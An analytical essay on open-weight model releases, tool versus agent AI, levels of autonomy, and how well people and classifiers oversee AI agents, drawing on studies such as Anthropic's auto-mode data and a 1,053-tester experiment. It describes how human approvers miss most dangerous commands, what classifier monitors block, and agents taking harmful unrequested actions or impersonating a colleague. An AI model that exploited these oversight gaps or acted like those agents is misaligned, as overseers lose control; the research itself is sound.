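In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group first and publishes the weights later, or not at all. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners two weeks of access, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement.

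The length of the delay matters. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and they had about five months before Anthropic judged that a comparable open-weight model had arrived. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but organisations also need time to install the repairs. A staged release also lets the developer stop if the first users find something alarming, but only if it is willing to. Moonshot went ahead with Kimi K3 after the British and American findings.

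Casper and colleagues say that thousands of downloadable text models have had their safeguards deliberately disabled, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tool for making synthetic sexual images of children. Sites that host models could also refuse to carry these altered models, and governments could require them to. Hosts would then need to recognise altered copies of known models. Researchers have methods for tracing which model another was derived from, but the institute says the main obstacle is building these methods into the sites. A determined person could still evade the checks or use a different site. The institute also lists identity checks on users and a halt to downloads as available measures, but gives no figures for how much misuse either would prevent.

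All this evidence is thin. The institute's ratings of the methods are its own researchers' best guesses, and Bengio and colleagues describe the technical protections for open-weight models as immature. Özcan and colleagues would therefore let a developer publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that it had dealt with the risks. They also see a difficulty with leaving this to each company, because one developer's caution achieves little if another releases something equivalent. In 2025, for example, Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of its possible use for weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that did better on general tests.

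### Choices that could enable an attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines such decisions together. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. Here the disaster is a major terrorist attack that uses AI, either by hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and the paper considers how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. It ends with two imaginary scenarios and nine predictions worded so that events could prove them wrong.

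This is a useful way to find weak points in a chain of overseers, since an attack might need several overseers to fail, but it is not evidence that an attack is likely. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many of the expected AI threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a good reason to doubt elaborate scenarios. But open-weight models are already cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, so the historical pattern becomes less reassuring as they become more reliable.

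### What openness offers, and to whom

The UK AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Outsiders can examine, test and adapt such a model directly, and no small group of companies controls who may use it. The publication of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge that comprehensive evidence for open-weight AI itself is lacking.

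Users of a downloaded model also don't depend on the developer's service. When Fable 5 went offline in June, all its customers lost access, including honest ones, but anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own computers would have been unaffected.

Hugging Face is the best example of a defender who gained from openness. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 to help fight them off after a commercial frontier model had refused (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Judging intentions from text can deny defenders help, because someone investigating an attack may have to ask much the same questions as the attacker.

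Z.ai argues more broadly that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, not just the few companies that control closed models. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's safeguards, agree that defenders can benefit from the model's abilities.

Experts disagree about whether defenders gain more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. The attacks of autumn 2026 support Papadatos's view, at least in the short term. The attackers used familiar weaknesses, so a lack of tools for finding flaws was not the victims' main problem.

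Hugging Face has engineers skilled enough that they could use a downloaded model during an attack. Large organisations that register in advance can get similar help from a closed model. Capable defenders benefit most from open models when they can't register or when a closed model refuses their requests. A hospital without security staff gains little from either kind of model unless someone else uses it for them.

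## Is AI that does not act on its own easier to control, and does it stay that way?

An AI system that only gives advice is less likely to cause accidents than one that acts, because a person can catch a mistake before it takes effect. But it may not stay limited to advice for long. A short program can turn a model that answers questions into an agent, and many people who use agents stop approving each action. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default settings of Claude Code, its programming agent, so that users on individual and team plans no longer have to approve each step in new sessions.

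### The case that tools are manageable

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for AI as a tool in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants nobody to build a system that combines high degrees of autonomy, generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and capability. He calls AI systems that don't combine all three "Tool AI".

Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. A bidding program in an online auction acts by itself but can only bid. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. A strong chatbot is already general and capable, and letting it act by itself adds the third property.

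Aguirre claims that AI tools are "probably manageable" under several conditions, not that they are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. People must make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, its developer must be able to state how likely it is to fail and justify that estimate, as other safety-critical industries do. Governments must strictly limit what developers can release to the public, because users can remove the safety measures from a published model. The systems must also stay about as powerful as the best ones of 2025, and people must have the will to manage them and coordinate their efforts.

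Two of these conditions no longer hold. By December 2026, anyone could download models more capable than those Aguirre was writing about, and developers had published them with little or no delay. So Aguirre's argument gives little support to the claim that people already control below-frontier AI.

Another argument for control is that AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, which organisations can manage with methods that engineers already use. For example, a company can cap and audit transfers, let its payments system read invoices but not add new suppliers, and hold each transfer long enough for somebody to reverse it. These methods also work on systems that act by themselves. People who take this view doubt that having a reviewer approve every action would work well. They expect the reviewer to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose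 business to a less careful competitor. They also expect the market to help, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That is plausible when the company bears the losses from those mistakes, but in a fraud the losses fall on somebody else.

Some researchers would instead prohibit full autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) applies the term only to AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. It accepts systems that pursue objectives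 people have set, even if those systems adapt to their surroundings.

ARTEX, the attack software behind many of the break-ins of autumn 2026, comes close to meeting the first definition, because its agents can work through an attack without anyone approving their commands. But it does not meet the second, because the user gives it the goal. A ban on AI that sets its own objectives would not cover most misuse, because a person chooses the objective.

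### Five roles for the user

Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and names five levels after the user's role. The paper's example is an agent that helps with a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
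|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page or completes a line of code when the user wants help. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes. |
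| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, questions and data. It turns to the user only for things like a password, or to confirm the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its work and switch it off, but cannot redirect it. |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. A model below the frontier is therefore not necessarily less autonomous.

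The clerk who approves payments before they go out is an approver. Feng and colleagues see two difficulties with this role. An approver who is not otherwise involved in the work may stop paying attention and approve things without thinking. The agent may also misjudge which actions are important enough to need approval.

Agents at the fourth and fifth levels can pose similar risks of misuse. Feng and colleagues imagine a test of whether an agent can earn money, in which one agent succeeds alone and another succeeds only if a user approves a step. If the approval is simple, the second agent is about as risky as the first, even though it fails the test alone, because a fraudster using it would approve the step.

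They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would test it with a person who gave it more and more help until it succeeded. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it. This is sensible for a finished product, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not obtain a certificate for every system that other people might build with it.

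### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer writes software that does the following:

1. It sends the model the user's goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a command line.
2. The model replies with text that names a tool and describes what to do with it.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
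4. It sends the longer conversation back to the model, and repeats the process until the model replies that the task is finished.

Human approval is a pause between the second and third steps, and the software's developer decides whether to include it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, determined by the model, the product's design and how the user supervises it.

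The loop is easy to write. Developers interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) described it as straightforward, and 17 of the 20 teams had built their own software instead of using a ready-made framework. Criminals don't even have to write the loop themselves, because ARTEX supplies it for models that can also work as ordinary chatbots.

Putting a model in a loop does not make it a good agent. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled partway through AISI's simulated company network. The limit was the model's ability, so a later model that is capable enough could get through the network with the same software.

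The developer of a closed model can see each request for a tool, but customers usually write the surrounding software, so the developer may not see how the steps fit together. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate requests from these customers into a single session.

### The debate over tool AI

People were arguing about whether AI would remain a tool long before language models could use a command line. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted to work out how to give very intelligent machines safe goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that the institute had neglected a safer possibility, a machine with no goals of its own.

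Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays that action and explains the calculation, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always make the software display the action instead of executing it. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for most or all existing software and expected it to be possible for very advanced AI too. Such a tool would have no reason to deceive its user, since it would not be trying to bring anything about.

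One objection to tool AI was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a significant concession, because it means tool AI stays safe only if somebody can prevent others from turning it into an agent, and nobody can do that once a capable model is available for download.

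The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. As the machine's part of a job gets faster, the person becomes the bottleneck. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose a job takes an hour, of which a person spends six minutes checking the result. Leaving out the check saves 10% of the time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its part shrinks from 54 minutes to 5.4, and leaving out the check now saves more than half of what remains. The temptation to remove the reviewer therefore grows as AI improves, even if the reviewer works as fast as ever.

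Gwern adds that the reviewer may also contribute less over time. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of computers, having a human partner was at first a clear advantage. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games. People also check a system less as they come to trust it more.

The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose what to read, run an experiment or spend longer on a hard question. It can also choose to do nothing, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has learned when acting helps. One reply is that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and making it an agent adds only a little. GLM-5.3 is some evidence for Gwern's view, since its skill at finding security flaws came from further training as a programming agent. Even if the reply is right, it gives little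 reassurance about control, because the small addition that turns a model into an agent is easy to make.

*Tools want to become agents* notes that if someone asks a very capable AI tool for the best plan, the plan may well be to use the AI as an agent, since it is its owner's most effective resource. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are deliberately making their models more like agents because customers want them to.

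Karnofsky was right that a programmer can replace "execute" with "display", and every approval prompt does something similar. The remaining disagreement is whether people will choose to keep that step.

### How much freedom companies gave their agents in 2025

At first many companies kept people closely involved. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems that were in regular use or on trial with real users. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% reported ten at most and 47% reported fewer than five.

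The interviews suggest this was deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Other teams let an agent read a live system but not change it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that was in an isolated test environment.

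A good reason to keep runs short is that an early error can spread for a long time before the run visibly fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came about 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would mean an error at about step 9 that spread for about 33 more steps. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. In one case, an agent that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. A person who checked after ten steps would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

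These findings support the view that organisations can control AI by ordinary means. The teams limited their agents although no law required it, and they accepted less capable systems as a result. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may remain a design principle.

But the teams' main reason was that the agents were unreliable. Gwern expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and in 2025 they often were. The survey therefore fits both views, and a better test will be what companies do once agents make fewer mistakes. Its results also describe an earlier generation of models. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. A survey like this reaches companies that have something to lose if an agent fails, but is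 unlikely to reach the people who run ARTEX.

### What users did with approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and command, but they could switch on automatic approval. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20% of their sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

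Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these interruptions helped Claude with its work and had little to do with preventing harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more guidance.

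Anthropic also studied nearly a million uses of tools by its customers' own software. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. This is reassuring about the typical action, although Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none. People had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

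By the summer, many Claude Code users had removed permission prompts or were approving nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let any command run without a prompt, and another 43% had written one for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it not to ask again about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

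Users approved 97% of commands, but this does not prove they were careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. Plans are easier to judge than single commands, and people have opinions about them, so some rejections probably reflected taste more than safety. Still, the contrast suggests that people are more involved as consultants than as approvers, in Feng and colleagues' terms.

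Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate program called a classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's project, and Claude then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. It justified making it the default partly with an experiment in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves.

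The change is strong evidence for Gwern's prediction, at least in programming. Less than five months passed between the preview and the new default, and users had been removing the prompts on their own before that. There was also a commercial reason for the change, as Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more completed pieces of code for review, though the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic also says that the share of GitHub projects showing signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

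People who think AI is controllable can reply that Anthropic replaced one kind of control with another. Auto mode adds a check for people who had been bypassing all of them. It is the sort of method recommended in the ordinary-technology view, which never relied on a person approving every command. Anthropic argues that laws should not require such approvals, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its own figures on approval habits support it.

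In auto mode, a classifier, not a person, reviews Claude Code's actions, so Claude Code is no longer a supervised system. It therefore can't be called safe just because it does not act on its own. Anyone who wants to show that it is under control needs evidence about how well the classifier works.

Programming may also be a special case. Anthropic notes that people can test code before releasing it, while checking a legal or medical answer can take as much expertise as producing one. Users in law and medicine may be slower to stop requiring approval for an AI's actions, or may stop with fewer other ways to check its work.

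Claude Code's auto mode mainly protects users from their own agent. Its classifier checks, among other things, whether an action matches what the user intended. A harmful action passes that check if the user intended it, so other safeguards have to catch the misuse. Anthropic could restore Claude Code's old default with an update, but it could not add an approval step to software that someone else has built around a downloaded model.

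## How often do people catch what an AI system gets wrong?

How often people catch AI errors varies widely with the task and how the review is organised. In a 2026 experiment, paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands that seemed to come from an AI agent. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, however, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who didn't, with no more false alarms.

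The reviewers in these studies had no wish to let anything harmful through, so the results say little about misuse.

### Why mistakes slip past a reviewer

Suppose the system that prepares a company's payments gets one in 500 wrong. A clerk who approves every payment without looking will be right 99.8% of the time, and may see no sign of a problem for weeks. Careful checking takes effort every time and almost never finds an error, so the clerk has little reason to keep doing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and watch a machine less closely when they are busy with other work.

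The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants. Designers automate a job because people make mistakes, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Taking over also requires skills that fade without regular practice, and the machine now does the work that kept people in practice. A more reliable machine leaves its operators with less practice, and when it does fail, the situation is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than the old job did.

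Automation bias makes an AI system's mistakes harder to catch. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when a clerk pays an invalid invoice because the system marked it as valid. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate invoice that the system did not flag.

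*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. People with the weak form follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence they could easily have consulted, while those with the strong form have seen the evidence and follow the machine anyway. More time or a lighter workload might help a clerk who never opened the invoice, but it would probably do less for one who read the correct amount and decided that the computer must be right.

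### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Experts resist wrong advice better than beginners, but it still misleads them often. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and 2025. In one of them, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of an AI system that sometimes suggested the wrong category. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. In another study, of 30 doctors reading heart traces, wrong automated diagnoses cut trainee heart specialists' accuracy from 85% to 42% and the other doctors' from 86% to 27%.

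Researchers planted these errors, so doctors would see ones like them less often in a clinic. But whether people control an AI system depends on what they do when it is wrong.

How often people catch an AI's error also depends on the kind of error. Less experienced radiologists made more errors of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common in all groups. In another study in the review, people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. A false alarm gives the reviewer something specific to check, but catching a miss requires searching the whole image as if the AI weren't there.

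Not every study found automation bias. In a Dutch experiment about ending teachers' contracts, people were more likely to follow an algorithm's low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. They used the advice selectively, when it fitted a stereotype. Romeo and Conti looked for studies of over-reliance, so we can't use their review to estimate how common the problem is in ordinary work. But the review shows that a qualified reviewer may miss more than half of a system's errors.

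### Are people and AI better together?

Many experiments have compared three arrangements: a person alone, an AI system alone, and a person who has the AI's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tests with different scoring, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

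g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ spread of the scores,

where the spread is the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better to use only the better of the two.

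The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). For tasks such as writing text or making images, the average was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to rule out zero. When people alone were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

In a set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when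 it is right.

This supports the view that weaker AI is easier to supervise, as long as "weaker" means weaker than the reviewer. A model far below the frontier can still be better than its reviewer at a particular task. As models at every level improve, fewer reviewers will outperform the models they check.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight. A reviewer who overrules a good system too often lowers average accuracy but may still stop an error that would have done serious damage. The experiments cover only the tasks that researchers chose to study, with AI from 2023 or earlier.

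### Feedback may change the result

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, it made no clear difference whether the AI explained its answer or stated how confident it was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this is because participants had no chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only ten included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after each case.

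The table gives their estimates of how the combination compared with the better of the two alone.

| Experiments | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With AI explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

According to these figures, an explanation does harm if people can't find out whether it was any good. A fluent justification may make a wrong answer more convincing, but people who see the outcome can learn which explanations to believe.

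The evidence for this is tentative. Only the estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. No experiment in the collection gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for trials that test the idea directly.

If they are right, many real reviewers are in a poor position to learn. A clerk who wrongly blocks a payment will soon hear from an angry supplier, but may not hear about a wrongly approved one for months, if ever, so the feedback mostly encourages the clerk to approve payments.

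### When the AI acts: the experiment with 1,053 testers

Reviewing an agent's actions is harder in some ways than judging advice. Requests for approval come one after another, often as technical commands, and interrupt someone who wants to get on with the job.

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

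Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, the classifier behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like fatigue or habit, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Shorter sessions would help only a little, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Most of the problem must have other causes, perhaps how hard the commands are to read or how little reason the testers had to read them.

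The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how vigilant people are in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do real harm. A programmer whose own files are at risk may look more carefully, but may also be under more pressure and have clicked through thousands of these requests before. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. And a catch rate doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Still, more realistic conditions would have to change the result a great deal to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

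Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which a person approved each action, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model did the grading.

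*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In this study, by a researcher named Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

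### How programmers supervise their agents

Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of single permission requests, so they seem to take plans more seriously. But the agent may not follow a good plan after they approve it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers put a lot of work into instructions and plans, and they reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and one said that what the agent does in between didn't matter to them. Anyone who supervises this way can miss an action that has no visible effect on the code, such as reading a file of passwords.

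The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the code. They accepted it if it passed its tests, or skimmed it for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the area was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." By Manheim and Homewood's measure of supervision, this developer had complete coverage, but their detection rate may have been close to zero.

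Dhanorkar and colleagues see such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything a fast and complex system does. They interviewed people in the summer of 2025, mostly at one technology company, and the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would give developers more to check and more reason to skip checking.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers a year later. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. It seems more likely that heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and have more requests to get through than that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

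Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn against reading too much into a history of approvals. Someone who has allowed the same kind of action 50 times may want the agent to do it without asking, or may just be tired of being asked. Software that learns a user's preferences from past clicks can't easily distinguish the two, and may give the agent permanent permission when the user was only tired.

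Experienced users are aware of some of these problems. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how often an agent asks for guidance, surveyed 21 of them. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code, which would also make bugs harder to spot. All these studies rely on developers' self-reports and none has a representative sample, so they are better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

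### A success: breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with using AI to set the number of radiologists per scan, and randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other in 2021 and 2022. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

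Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
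| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The new arrangement also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Interval cancers fell by 12%, from 93 cases to 82, which could easily be chance, although news reports emphasised it. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse, meaning that it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It succeeded narrowly, since the data are compatible with between 35% fewer and 18% more. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant. Finding more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble can raise sensitivity, but that explanation is less likely here because sensitivity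 rose for invasive cancers and not for those that had yet to spread into nearby tissue.

The trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI, so they may well have deferred to it on some scans where it was wrong. But the arrangement as a whole worked about as well as two radiologists, or better, despite any automation bias. This is compatible with the experiment in which wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists, because the gains can outweigh the losses if the AI is seldom wrong and often points out something a tired reader would have missed.

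Much of the success probably comes from how the organisers divided the work. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI did not clear anyone on its own. Its main job was to direct the radiologists' limited attention to the women most likely to have cancer. The radiologists were specialists doing a familiar task, and the researchers followed the women for two years to find out what screening had missed. Few companies that ask an employee to approve an agent's commands have both specialists doing familiar work and a similar check for missed errors.

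Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers think it could be especially useful where health workers are scarce. But if hospitals train fewer radiologists as a result, or if new radiologists never learn to read scans without AI, human review could weaken over time. The trial was too short to test for this.

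### Do doctors lose their skill?

A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, seemed to confirm Bainbridge's fear. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The doctors then used the tool on some days but not others, and the researchers looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648.

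Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes over the winter could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed about the same, although these are too rare for the comparison to mean much.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so they may have stopped trying as hard instead. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that regular use of such tools can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". The result is the same for a patient examined without AI, but effort should be easier to restore than skill.

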